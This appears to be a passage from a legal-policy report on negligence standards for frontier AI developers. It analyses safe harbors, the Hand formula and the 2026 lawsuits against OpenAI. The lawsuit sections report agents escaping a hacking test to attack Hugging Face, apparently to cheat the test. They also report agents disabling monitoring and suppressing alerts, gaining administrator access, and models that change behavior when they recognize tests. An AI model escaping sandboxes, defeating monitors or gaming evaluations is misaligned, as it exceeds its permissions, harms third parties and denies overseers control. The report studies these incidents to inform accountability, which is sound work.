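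Kierans and colleagues take their main example from NIST, whose guidance on generative AI suggests that organizations plan how to halt a system that poses an unacceptable risk. They reason that a court would probably consider NIST's recommendations reasonable because NIST is even-handed and consults widely. Developers have also publicly acknowledged catastrophic risks, and the 2023 White House commitments named NIST's framework as a source of shared standards. The paper concludes that many developers were falling short of reasonable care because they appeared to have no plan for halting such a system, and it cites *The T.J. Hooper* to show that common practice would not excuse them.

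The case supports only part of this argument. It shows that a court can demand more than the industry does, but also that no outside text automatically sets the standard. A jury could decide that NIST's suggestion was unnecessary for a particular company, or that it did not go far enough. A developer that lacked a plan would also be liable for that only if having one would have prevented the harm. The factual claim is also out of date, because most of the frameworks that METR later compared included conditions for halting a deployment.

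Kierans and colleagues later say, more carefully, that courts "may consider" NIST's framework as evidence of reasonable practice, which largely agrees with van der Merwe and colleagues. The two papers still differ because the stronger passages in *Catastrophic Liability* treat a voluntary recommendation as a duty in itself, while *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* treats it as persuasive evidence, which a developer can rebut.

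A legislature can turn compliance with a voluntary standard from evidence that a jury may reject into a complete defense. Ohio did so for data breaches with its Data Protection Act of 2018. A company sued in tort for poor data security can defeat the claim by proving that it maintained and followed a written cybersecurity program that "reasonably conforms" to a recognized framework. The act lists several, including NIST's cybersecurity framework and a family of international standards. The program must suit the company's size and resources and the sensitivity of its data.

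Other states offer less protection. Utah passed a similar defense in 2021, but a company cannot use it if it knew about a threat, failed to act within a reasonable time, and suffered a breach as a result. Connecticut's law of the same year protects a company only from punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct, so the victim can still recover compensation. The protection does not cover gross negligence.

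Ohio's approach would be riskier for frontier AI. Several of the cybersecurity texts on its list name specific controls, such as limiting who can log in and keeping records of access. Outsiders wrote these controls, and an expert can check whether a company follows them. NIST's AI framework sets no risk limits, so if an AI safe harbor required only conformity with it, a developer could win by following limits it had set itself. Under SB 1047, a court would have been free to reject those limits, because the bill listed factors for the court to consider but made none of them conclusive. Adding an exception like Utah's to a safe harbor would help, since a developer that knew its safeguards had failed a test could not rely on its paperwork.

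### The Hand formula

A court that does not want to rely on custom, policies or published standards can weigh the burden of a precaution against the harm it would prevent. Hand expressed this as a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose while its attendant was away. A defendant who failed to take a precaution is negligent if the burden of the precaution (B) is less than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L). If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the reduction in probability.

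Suppose a system for monitoring AI agents costs $20 million a year and would reduce the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss from 1% to 0.5%. The expected benefit is 0.5% of $10 billion, or $50 million a year. Since that is more than the system costs, leaving it out is negligent under the formula, even if every rival leaves it out too.

The answer changes quickly when the probabilities change:

| Yearly chance of the loss without monitoring | Yearly chance with monitoring | Expected loss avoided each year | Is omitting a $20 million system negligent? |
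|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | $50 million | Yes |
| 1% | 0.9% | $10 million | No |
| 0.4% | 0.2% | $20 million | Break-even |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | $5 million | No |

An outsider cannot use the developer's accident record to tell which row is right. If the yearly chance of the loss is 1%, the chance of going five years without one is about 95%. If the yearly chance is 0.1%, the five-year chance is about 99.5%. Five years without a loss are therefore almost equally likely in both cases, although the developer is negligent only in the first.

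Better evidence would come from near misses, records of what agents tried to do, and tests of how often the monitor catches them. The developer holds most of this material. A plaintiff can demand it after suing, but she still needs an expert to turn it into a probability, and the records contain only what the developer chose to measure. Even the developer may have no reliable estimate. A court could apply the formula independently and still reach a result that depends on the developer's evaluations and scoring rules.

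One response is to change who loses when the probability is uncertain. Under the stronger version of Ramakrishnan's malfunction doctrine, the developer would have to persuade the jury that it had been careful. If it had never tried to measure how well its monitor worked, the resulting uncertainty would count against it. Jurors would not need to choose an exact probability, and the usual instructions do not ask them to.

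The cost of a precaution can be as uncertain as its benefit. Suppose that the monitor also blocks legitimate security research worth $40 million a year to the public. This raises the total burden to $60 million, more than the $50 million benefit, so omitting the system is no longer negligent. Ramakrishnan considers this sensitivity to public benefits an important advantage of negligence over strict liability, which applies however careful a company was. But the developer will usually know more about these benefits than the plaintiff, and has an incentive to emphasize them.

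Sometimes the only effective precaution is not to release the model, which is expensive. The law professor Gabriel Weil argues that negligence law cannot deal with harmful behavior that nobody knows how to predict or prevent, because a court could not name a reasonable precaution that the developer failed to take. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model can itself be careless. He cites *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), in which the Pennsylvania Supreme Court said that a drug company violates its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. On this reasoning, a developer could not defend a release just by showing that its competitors had accepted the same unpredictable risk.

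Negligence law also counts losses that a company could not afford to pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with $5 billion in assets that could cause $200 billion in harm. It can choose a basic safety system for $10 million, an advanced one for $50 million or a comprehensive one for $200 million. These would leave a 1%, 0.5% or 0.1% chance of that harm, respectively. The Hand formula favors the comprehensive system, because it costs $150 million more than the advanced one but would reduce the expected harm by a further $800 million.

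The developer's own calculation is different because it can lose only $5 billion. With the basic system, its expected loss is $50 million. The advanced system would cost $40 million more and reduce that loss by only $25 million, so under strict liability the developer would not buy it. Under a negligence rule, the developer would pay the extra $40 million if doing so would satisfy a court and let it escape liability altogether.

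Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the developer a significant incentive to choose either of the better systems. On his figures, that incentive is strong enough to justify the advanced system but not the comprehensive one, which would cost $190 million more than the basic system to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. If every developer made this calculation, the advanced system would become the industry custom. A jury that accepted the custom would approve a level of safety based on what the companies could afford to lose rather than the harm they could cause.

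### Whether keeping records protects a developer

Kierans and colleagues think developers can protect themselves by documenting their safety work thoroughly. Aviation software makers keep detailed records that regulators can audit, and Kierans and colleagues argue that this has made liability more predictable without preventing innovation. They also cite research on nuclear operators, in which judges, lawyers and insurers indicated that good governance records could significantly reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits.

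Ramakrishnan is much less optimistic. A developer that investigates a danger may create evidence that its model caused an injury and that it knew about the risk. Evidence that it knew can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. Manufacturers of toxic substances have had the same reason to avoid testing their products. Regulators often require testing in other dangerous industries, but he thinks oversight of frontier AI is too weak to offset this incentive.

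Both accounts are plausible because they concern different records. A report that a developer found a flaw and fixed it will probably help the developer in court, while a report that it released the model despite a known flaw will help the plaintiff. A company that expects lawsuits therefore has a reason to document its procedures in detail but ask fewer questions about whether they work, which can turn a useful structure into a merely symbolic one.

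Ramakrishnan also considers it an advantage of negligence that company lawyers can make an argument for safety that they could not make under strict liability. A company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that matching or exceeding best practices for testing and safeguards will provide some protection if a disaster leads to a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan may be right, since lawyers are often more cautious than the people who want to release a model. But personnel professionals gave employers much the same advice about grievance procedures. The advice will improve safety only if courts check whether the recommended practices work.

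Kierans and colleagues propose a federal program that would limit the liability of developers with certified safety practices, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps the nuclear industry's liability for accidents. Ramakrishnan instead wants the government or credibly neutral experts to make sure that developers investigate and reduce risks before an accident happens, with negligence suits as a backstop. Van der Merwe and his coauthors likewise urge legislatures to be cautious about letting regulatory compliance shield developers from suits.

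A liability cap would make the quality of certification extremely important, as would Ball's proposal to protect developers with private certificates. *Catastrophic Liability* describes how Japanese nuclear operators overlooked uncomfortable evidence while following formal compliance procedures before the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Its proposed certificates are therefore supposed to require proof that a company is learning from problems. If certifiers checked only that a developer had a written plan to halt a dangerous model, the developer could save billions of dollars with a plan that nobody intended to use.

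## The 2026 lawsuits over developers' safeguards

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, asking a court to decide whether the company's safeguards were adequate. The state is suing under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and under public nuisance law, which protects the community from unreasonable dangers. It does not rely on negligence law. Florida and several private plaintiffs have also sued OpenAI over ChatGPT, and some of their claims do allege negligence. In the days after California filed, no court ruled on the state's claims, and OpenAI responded to them only in statements to the press.

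### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack. KQED explains that OpenAI had told the models to hack, but not to leave the test environment or break into another company's servers. Fortune (2026) reported that the agents escaped onto the internet and attacked Hugging Face, apparently looking for information that would help them cheat on the test. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. According to California's complaint, about 1,200 agents used a message board and about 700 joined the attack, which lasted two and a half days. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing.

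OpenAI does not deny that its agents did this, and it has called the attack a "warning shot". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the company also admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. The parties therefore disagree mainly about what the law required OpenAI to do before the attack.

California alleges that the attack was one of many incidents. It says OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents over 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK notes that this is the company's own count of incidents, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. In another incident, an agent allegedly broke into an Australian government health statistics portal. OpenAI replied that it has not identified another incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents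 hacking a software platform*).

California is seeking an injunction, the return of any money or property that OpenAI acquired through unfair competition, and the profits from the alleged misconduct. Each of the two named defendants also faces a penalty of $2,500 per violation, so the total depends on how a court counts violations. Together they would owe $400,000 if the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations, or $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that the agents allegedly took against Hugging Face.

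### Broken promises about monitoring

California claims that OpenAI misled the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments, called sandboxes. To support this claim, the state alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and kept testing after it had evidence that its safeguards were too weak. This part of the case depends on what OpenAI told the public, because breaking a secret policy would not have misled anyone.

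California alleges that OpenAI never implemented the continuous, robust monitoring that its public *Preparedness Framework* calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report. OpenAI could reply that the requirement covered models its staff used for everyday work, not models undergoing tests. It made a similar argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, saying that an ambiguous clause did not apply.

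That argument would be less useful against a claim of deception. Under the Unfair Competition Law, a court asks whether members of the public were likely to be deceived, so what OpenAI privately meant matters less. Someone who read that OpenAI continuously monitored dangerous models would probably not guess that it made an exception for tests in which it had removed some of the models' protections.

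The deception claim also lets California rely on the *Preparedness Framework* even though OpenAI has designated the looser *Frontier Governance Framework* for SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law applies to any misleading business statement, including one in a voluntary framework or a blog post.

But California would still be holding OpenAI to standards that OpenAI chose. A similar claim would therefore pose little risk to a developer like Lowfield, which promised nothing specific.

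### Safeguards that were inadequate whatever the policy said

California's broader allegation, that OpenAI lacked adequate safeguards, does not depend on a promise. According to Myrow, the core questions include whether this kind of incident was foreseeable and whether OpenAI should have taken more precautions. A jury in a negligence case would consider much the same questions.

The California Attorney General says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" and points out that OpenAI had been warning about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. The state also alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections from its models while experimenting with them, and that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other organizations' resources.

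A developer can have a good reason to remove a model's protections for a test. Testers cannot measure how well a model can hack if it refuses to, and the developer needs that measurement to decide whether the model has reached a capability threshold. But without the model's own restraints, the developer depends much more on the sandbox and on whoever is watching it. California alleges that OpenAI's sandbox was "flawed and exploitable" and that nobody was overseeing it properly.

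The word "adequate" still needs a definition. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told reporters that the law is simple "whether it's a car or a toy": a company should not build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards. But car and toy makers have to meet detailed federal safety standards, and no equivalent exists for testing AI agents that can hack. Much of the toy standard was voluntary until Congress made it compulsory in 2008.

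Under public nuisance law, the judge can decide without a detailed standard. California argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value, a comparison that resembles the Hand formula and does not depend on what OpenAI promised or what its competitors do. OpenAI could respond that testing dangerous abilities has great social value because it shows which models need stronger safeguards. That is true, but the state objects to how OpenAI ran its tests. The judge would need to ask what a better sandbox or closer monitoring would have cost, and whether OpenAI could still have learned what it needed.

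In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies liable under nuisance law for promoting lead paint for use inside homes decades earlier. The practice was legal and common at the time, but the companies knew it was dangerous. The ruling suggests that a company cannot defeat a nuisance claim just by showing that its rivals did the same. But a court might treat OpenAI's case differently, because OpenAI was conducting internal tests, while the paint companies had promoted a product to the public.

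### Why SB 53 may not have covered the attack

California's emergency officials concluded that SB 53, which was meant to keep the state informed of serious incidents, did not require OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face. According to Mission Local, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services told legislators in August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The act requires developers to report four kinds of incident. Three of them involve death, bodily injury or harm from a catastrophic risk, and nobody has alleged that the attack killed or injured anyone.

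The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and must show that catastrophic risk has materially increased. In a legal commentary, LawAI says the attack may have met some of these conditions, but it is far from clear that it met them all. OpenAI had designed the test to see whether its models could hack, not whether they would escape. A lawyer could therefore argue that the exception for evaluations did not apply, but would still have to prove the deception and the increased risk.

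Even if OpenAI had no duty to report the attack, it may have violated SB 53's duties to follow its own framework and avoid misleading statements. Those duties apply even if no one is hurt. California's Unfair Competition Law allows the state to treat a violation of another statute as an unlawful business practice. Neither of California's two claims directly seeks SB 53's penalties, and the state can seek an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law without proving that OpenAI's conduct involved a catastrophic risk.

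*California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, thinks the governor should have signed SB 1047. He is probably right about reporting. SB 1047 would have required developers to report certain incidents within 72 hours, including a model acting autonomously without a user's request, if the incident demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had died. But the bill's duty of reasonable care also concerned only critical harm, so California might have struggled to use it against OpenAI over the damage to Hugging Face.

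According to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California in August to strengthen it. A company that has just experienced this kind of failure may know better than legislators which reports would have helped. Asking for changes also gives it an early chance to influence the wording of a new duty.

### OpenAI's reply and industry custom

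OpenAI told the press that every major AI lab has identified the same challenge. Its lawyers could build on that remark to argue that the company met the industry's standard, though OpenAI has not made that argument in court. They would need to show that other developers used similar sandboxes and monitoring when they tested similarly capable models.

Some of the evidence could help the developers. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their AI systems hacked into places they should not have. Johnson (2026) notes in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* that evaluators such as METR have told Congress that many frontier companies rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or on written instructions to restrain them. If that is common practice, OpenAI may be able to show that its monitoring was normal. California could answer that the whole industry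 monitors too little, much as the court in *The T.J. Hooper* faulted tug owners in general for doing without radios.

The defense could also backfire, because if every major lab had identified the problem before July, OpenAI would struggle to argue that it could not have foreseen the attack. The defense is more persuasive if the other labs learned of the problem only afterwards, but then their experience is weak evidence of what OpenAI should have done at the time. Labs with the same problem may also have taken different precautions. Another developer may have noticed an escape within minutes, for example, while OpenAI allegedly learned of this one from the victim days later.

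On 12 November, four days before California sued, a group of nonprofits sued five developers. Industry custom is a less natural defense when so much of the industry is being sued together, because a judge who doubts all five companies' practices will not want to measure one company against the other four.

Politicians may also help create a custom. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that in September, Wiener and legislators from New York and Illinois called on the leading AI companies to establish an industry-wide safety pact. Major developers have since signed a nonbinding agreement organized by the White House. A specific pact would make it easier to hold a company responsible for doing less than its competitors, but a vague one would mostly help companies, since each could say it had done what the industry agreed to do.

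### Florida's suit and the states' October suits

On 1 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face, Florida sued five OpenAI companies and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, over ChatGPT. Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices* lists ten counts: four of deceptive and unfair trade practices, two of negligence, two under product liability law, and one each of fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. According to PPC Land (2026), the state is seeking an injunction, damages, the company's profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of up to $10,000 per violation.

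The Florida Attorney General alleges that OpenAI and Altman disregarded repeated warnings from experts inside and outside the company and falsely assured users that ChatGPT was safe. The warnings are a more independent measure of adequate safeguards than the company's own policies, because an outside expert can fault OpenAI for lacking a precaution it never promised. But a warning shows only that OpenAI knew about a danger, so the court would still have to decide what a careful company would have done about it.

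Florida's negligence counts could require the court to define reasonable care directly, which California's claims do not. But any ruling would concern a chatbot's effects on its users, so it would not settle how a developer should contain an agent that can hack. Florida has also filed a motion to bar new models without outside oversight. If the court granted it, an overseer would help decide which safeguards were adequate, but would need its own standard for doing so.

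By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. The Associated Press reports that they accuse the company of hurting children and deceiving adults through a chatbot that gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or others. They say the chatbot pretends to be compassionate while preying on vulnerable people. Deception is therefore central to the suits, and the natural measure is the difference between how ChatGPT presents itself and how it treats users. OpenAI replied in October that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving the model. A court would need to find out whether those protections work before giving them much weight.

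### The ChatGPT product liability cases

Individual plaintiffs have also brought coordinated product liability cases over ChatGPT. In one, a woman suing as Jane Doe alleges that the chatbot worsened a user's delusions and helped him plan violence. She says OpenAI called her notice of abuse "extremely serious and troubling" but did not follow up. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, she is suing for negligence, design defect, failure to warn, and violation of the Unfair Competition Law.

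Doe's main evidence is that OpenAI knew about a particular danger and allegedly did nothing. A jury can understand that without choosing a capability threshold or comparing developers' frameworks. But her case would do little to clarify what precautions a developer should take before it receives a warning.

Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) also raises that question. It alleges that Altman overruled his safety team and compressed months of testing of GPT-4o, an earlier model, into a single week. If so, OpenAI's original plan is good evidence that its staff thought a week was too short, but it does not prove that the law required months of testing.

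Design defect claims give courts another way to judge a product. One California test weighs a design's risks against its benefits. If the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. This helps a plaintiff who has no access to OpenAI's records.

Industry practice can still influence the comparison. In *Kim v. Toyota Motor Corp.* (2018), which Toyota won, a driver blamed his crash on his pickup truck's lack of electronic stability control. The California Supreme Court said that evidence of other manufacturers' practices could be relevant to whether Toyota's design was reasonable, but that following industry custom was not a complete defense. An AI developer could therefore try to use its competitors' safeguards as evidence even in a case that does not require proof of carelessness.

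Product liability fits the Hugging Face attack less well, because Hugging Face was not using the models that attacked it and at least one of them was unreleased. The attack happened during a test, and frontier developers' most dangerous mistakes may happen in such tests, before there is a product to sue over.

### How an injunction could define adequate safeguards

If California wins an injunction against OpenAI, the judge will have to specify what the company must do. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state's suit would force the company to implement monitoring systems and secure testing environments. According to the L.A. Times, OpenAI says it has already begun to strengthen its controls on agents, test them in more isolated environments, and invest in stopping misaligned behavior more quickly.

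These lists are very similar, so a judge looking for workable language could easily borrow OpenAI's. The repairs OpenAI described would then become a legal duty. This might be good, since the company knows better than anyone how the agents escaped, but it also has an interest in describing repairs it can afford.

California says OpenAI has refused to provide detailed information about the incidents. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times. If the state is right, it may find it hard to write an alternative, and OpenAI's control over the evidence could give the company considerable influence over the remedy.

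An order that only required monitoring would not be enough, because OpenAI could comply by installing a monitor that its agents could switch off. According to the complaint, OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The judge could instead require regular attempts to disable the monitor and have an outside expert check the results and how quickly a person noticed each attempt.

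Bonta once preferred to leave such details to OpenAI. In September 2025, after deaths that families linked to chatbots, he and Delaware's attorney general warned the company about ChatGPT's safety. The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025) quotes him as saying, "We leave it to them for the how," and reports that he said he was interested in the outcome. An injunction could similarly set a result, such as how quickly OpenAI must detect an escape, and let the company choose the method.

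The order would bind only OpenAI, but as Myrow points out, it could send a signal to the company's rivals. Their lawyers would know which precautions one judge considered adequate, and a later plaintiff could ask why a rival had not taken them.

### How a settlement could do the same

The parties could also settle without any court deciding what the law requires. Settlements set no precedent and usually let the defendant deny wrongdoing. But their terms can become a model for other companies, as happened with the FTC privacy settlements that required companies to create comprehensive privacy programs.

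California and OpenAI have already made one such agreement. In 2025, Bonta cleared the company's plan to restructure after it accepted binding security commitments. One was an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarizes a Politico report. The committee, a structure of the kind Edelman studied, did not prevent the attack. It may still have prevented other problems, but a new settlement should not treat its approval as proof that a test is safe.

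OpenAI may have to negotiate with many other officials. Fifteen states have demanded that it preserve its records of the attack, as reported in The Next Web's *15 states want every record of the OpenAI agent*. The demand covers any notes that an agent left "for future versions of itself" about escaping the company's controls. Alabama has issued a subpoena over what its attorney general calls a "complete lack of oversight and adequate safeguards", and the FTC has opened an industry-wide investigation. OpenAI would have good reason to offer all of them the same terms. If they accepted, developers across the country could come to treat those terms as the legal minimum.

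A settlement could also end the search for evidence. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant records, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that court cases can reveal what happens inside technology companies if the cases don't settle before trial. Developers could therefore learn from an early settlement what monitoring to install without anyone learning why OpenAI's monitoring failed. California could avoid this by refusing to settle until OpenAI agrees to publish a detailed account of all 80 incidents, redacting only details that would help someone repeat an attack.

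## Whether courts and regulators will defer: the argument step by step

If a judge copied OpenAI's own list of repairs into an injunction, a developer's practice would become a legal duty in a single case. The argument that this will happen generally has five steps:

1. The legal duty stays open.
2. Developers' own documents are the most specific measure of that duty available.
3. Lawyers, regulators and auditors treat those documents as relevant.
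4. Judges and officials infer from the documents' existence that a developer's safeguards are adequate.
5. The law therefore asks no more of developers than they chose to do.

The conclusion depends on all five steps, so a legal rule that breaks any one of them would stop or at least weaken the process. The first three steps mostly describe what is already happening. The fourth is a prediction, and the fifth goes beyond what the employment evidence would support even if that prediction came true.

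### The legal duty stays open

None of the three state statutes sets a minimum level of safety. Singer and Phillips-Robins describe SB 53 as a flexible framework whose requirements companies can fill in as they establish best practices. Congress has not set a minimum either. Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* (2026) reports that several bipartisan proposals would require independent audits, evaluations before deployment and ways to shut down dangerous systems, but that none has become law.

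California may close the gap first. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the governor told state agencies to recommend changes to the law, including independent verification of safety frameworks. The agencies reported in November, with advice from four outside experts, three of them academics. Their main recommendation, according to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), was that the state, not the companies, should set baseline standards for every developer. If the legislature agreed, the argument's first step would fail in the state where most of the leading American developers are based.

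But the recommendations are not binding, as UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* points out, and Newsom leaves office in January. The legislature had a similar chance with SB 813 but dropped the commission that would have written the standards. The new state standards would also refer to national and international ones, which mostly let each company decide how much risk to accept. A baseline that required "appropriate" safeguards would leave the duty as open to interpretation as it is now.

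A statutory minimum breaks this step only if a developer can clearly fail to meet it. For example, a legislature could require any developer that tests a model with its protections removed to detect an escape within an hour. OpenAI took days to connect the July attack to its own test, so it would have violated that rule whatever it had promised in its framework. But legislators would have to choose the time limit, and an hour may be far too long if agents become able to do serious damage in minutes.

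An agency can revise a number more quickly. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the July version of SB 813 required a review of every standard at least once a year. An agency would still need technical advice, much of it from developers. OpenAI has already told the Associated Press that it wants to work with the attorney general's office on safety standards for the entire industry. But in a public rulemaking, other people can read and answer the company's advice, which they cannot do when a judge absorbs the same ideas from a lawyer's brief.

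### Developers' documents are the most specific measure

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims about AI systems still rely entirely on evaluations by the companies themselves or by outside assessors they select. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) adds that most of the researchers capable of evaluating frontier systems work for the companies building them. A judge who wants a precise test of "adequate" will find few that were created without developers' involvement.

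"Entirely" is too strong, since government institutes in Britain and the United States design some of their own tests and the EU's Code of Practice includes risks that developers did not choose. A bigger problem for this step is that developers' legal documents are becoming less specific, and cautious drafting leaves courts less to adopt. For example, OpenAI promises "appropriate" mitigations in its compliance framework, but that word would not help a judge decide which safeguards are "adequate".

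The judge would then have to look elsewhere, but many of the closest substitutes also come from developers: voluntary policies, system cards and the Frontier Model Forum's technical reports. California already relies on one of these, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*.

This step of the argument would fail if a public body had its own tests. Under the November recommendations, California would license verification organizations and could revoke the license of one that lost its independence. It would also consider having officials assign evaluators to developers. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes a METR staff member, Rif Saurous, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs. Having the state assign evaluators would reduce that pressure, but evaluators without the money and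 access to design their own tests would still use each company's tests.

### Lawyers, regulators and auditors treat them as relevant

Hardly anyone disputes the third step. California quotes OpenAI's own policies against the company, and Illinois will examine frameworks closely through its audits. Tam advises businesses that use frontier models to review their agreements with developers for emerging safety and reporting obligations, so the documents may also enter private contracts. CSIS sees an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI through published safety frameworks, and lists bills in Michigan and Massachusetts alongside the three enacted statutes.

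OpenAI has encouraged this. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* (2026), the company endorsed the Illinois act and released its *Frontier Governance Framework* on the day the state's House passed it. OpenAI designed the framework to match the three states' requirements, so it will look relevant to anyone applying them.

But treating an organization's own structures as relevant evidence often helps its opponents. In the employment study, judges who examined employers' structures found nearly half of them inadequate. A court could avoid the risk of deference by refusing to admit safety frameworks as evidence, but it would lose some of the best proof of what a developer knew. Legislators should probably not intervene at this step.

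It does carry the danger that the parties will argue only about what the documents cover. If both sides spend a trial on whether OpenAI monitored its agents as continuously as it promised, they may never ask whether it needed to run about 1,200 of them at once. A judge could guard against this by asking the plaintiff's expert to name precautions that the developer should have considered but that no developer's framework includes.

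### Judges and officials infer adequacy

No court has yet ruled on whether a frontier developer's safeguards were adequate, so the fourth step relies on a comparison with employment law. Edelman and colleagues found that judges deferred most when the plaintiff lacked clout and when the claim depended on something about the organization that a judge could not observe.

A judge will find it hard to see how good a safeguard is. If a monitor raises no alarm, it may have had nothing to catch, or it may have missed something. Bommasani and colleagues wrote in 2025 that AI evaluation lacked a rigorous science. The International AI Safety Report (2026) says that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behavior accordingly, so a good test result may reveal little about what a model will do after release. Even the developer's records may be unreliable. California alleges, according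 to IBTimes UK, that agents gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI. An agent with that access might be able to alter the logs.

A judge facing this uncertainty has much the same reason to trust a written procedure as a judge who cannot know a supervisor's motives. But an expert can often attack a safeguard again, whereas nobody can rerun an old promotion decision to find out whether race affected it. A court could order an exercise like the UK AI Security Institute's search for jailbreaks in GPT-5.3-Codex, if the developer had preserved the model and its safeguards as they were. This would work well for testing resistance to jailbreaks and the security of a test environment, but less well for finding a model's hidden tendencies, which may not appear if the model recognizes the test.

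The plaintiffs in the largest frontier AI cases have far more power than the typical employee in Edelman's data. Few of those employees had a government agency behind them, whereas state attorneys general, who can issue subpoenas and pay for experts, are now suing OpenAI themselves. The July attack had also been public for almost four months when California sued, and a judge who has read about it is unlikely to accept a review committee's approval as proof that the test was safe.

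California also has reasons to be lenient. The L.A. Times cites an August report that the state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI. According to budget projections, the money helped turn the state's deficit into a surplus. Californians elect their attorney general separately from the governor, which gives the office some independence, and Bonta did sue. But if a later attorney general chooses not to seek SB 53's penalties, nobody else can.

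Individual plaintiffs such as Jane Doe, who is suing over ChatGPT, are closer to the employees whom Edelman studied. In employment law, trial courts deferred before appeals courts did, and a private case with a poorly funded plaintiff is a likely place for deference to start again. A judge might write that OpenAI had a safety committee and a published framework and therefore took reasonable care. That opinion would not bind the judge in California's suit, but OpenAI's lawyers could quote it there.

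The timing of a decision may matter as much as the plaintiff. After a disaster, everyone knows that something failed, and a determined attorney general will look for the missing precaution. But officials deciding whether to investigate and auditors preparing annual reports usually work before any disaster, when they can read a developer's framework and system card but there is no victim. They are therefore more likely to defer than a judge in a famous case. Weak safeguards against biological misuse, for instance, could go unnoticed for years because nobody has yet exploited them.

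### The law asks no more than developers chose

The fifth step would not follow even if deference were widespread. Judges deferred in only a minority of the opinions that Edelman and colleagues studied, even when deference was most common, so employers still risked getting a judge who required more of them. AI developers cannot choose their judges either, and one very large verdict could cost more than years of extra precautions.

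Developers also do not choose their practices freely. OpenAI, for example, added risks to its compliance framework partly to meet European requirements. A court that looks to the industry for guidance may hold every developer to the standard of the most careful one.

These objections don't refute the weaker claim that courts will rarely require a precaution no developer has ever used. A plaintiff has to show that a precaution was feasible, and the easiest way is to point to a company that took it, as Judge Hand did in *The T.J. Hooper*. If no developer has ever held a model back for six months of independent testing, few judges will want to be the first to require it. Developers as a group would then set an upper limit on what the law requires, even if individual companies sometimes fell below it and lost in court.

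Judges can already prevent this step by telling jurors to weigh the cost and benefit of a precaution whether or not anyone uses it. That instruction would have more effect if expert witnesses could testify that a working version existed and what it cost. Governments could make such testimony possible by paying researchers to build safeguards that companies have no commercial reason to develop.

### Few cases and fast-changing frameworks

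Grievance procedures became normal over about three decades and thousands of court cases. The frontier AI statutes cover only a handful of companies, whose documents change quickly. OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023, replaced it in April 2025 and was revising it again by August 2026. A court ruling in 2029 on a model released in 2026 might be interpreting a text the developer had abandoned years earlier.

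The details of today's frameworks are therefore unlikely to become law. Their general form, with its thresholds, evaluations and safeguards, has changed less, and three legislatures have written it into statutes. Courts in employment cases began to trust grievance procedures once the general type was familiar, even though the procedures were not identical.

More cases may also arise as more models exceed the statutes' computing threshold. Mondaq reports that only a handful do now, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. New developers with small legal teams will probably copy an established company's framework, and the shared approach could look like long-standing custom by the time many disputes reach court. Until then, one ruling or settlement could have unusual influence because lawyers will have little else to cite.

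### The case for developer-led definition

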